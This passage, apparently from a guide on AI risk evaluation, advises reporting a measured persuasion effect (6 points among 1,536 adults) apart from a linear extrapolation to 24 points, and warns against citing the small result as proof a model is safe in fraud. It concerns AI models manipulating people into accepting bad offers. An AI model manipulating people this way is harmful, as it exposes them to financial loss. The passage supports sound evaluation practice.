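An evaluator should therefore report the measured result separately from any extrapolation. In the example above, the evaluator could write: "Among 1,536 adults who knew they might face pressure, the message raised acceptance of bad offers, each carrying a possible $1 loss, by 6 percentage points. We did not test stronger fear or larger losses. The effect at 2 standard deviations of fear would be 24 points if it grew linearly with fear, but we have no evidence that it does." A developer could reasonably use the 24-point estimate when deciding how strong its safeguards should be, but it could not cite the 6-point result as evidence that its model would do little harm in a real fraud.
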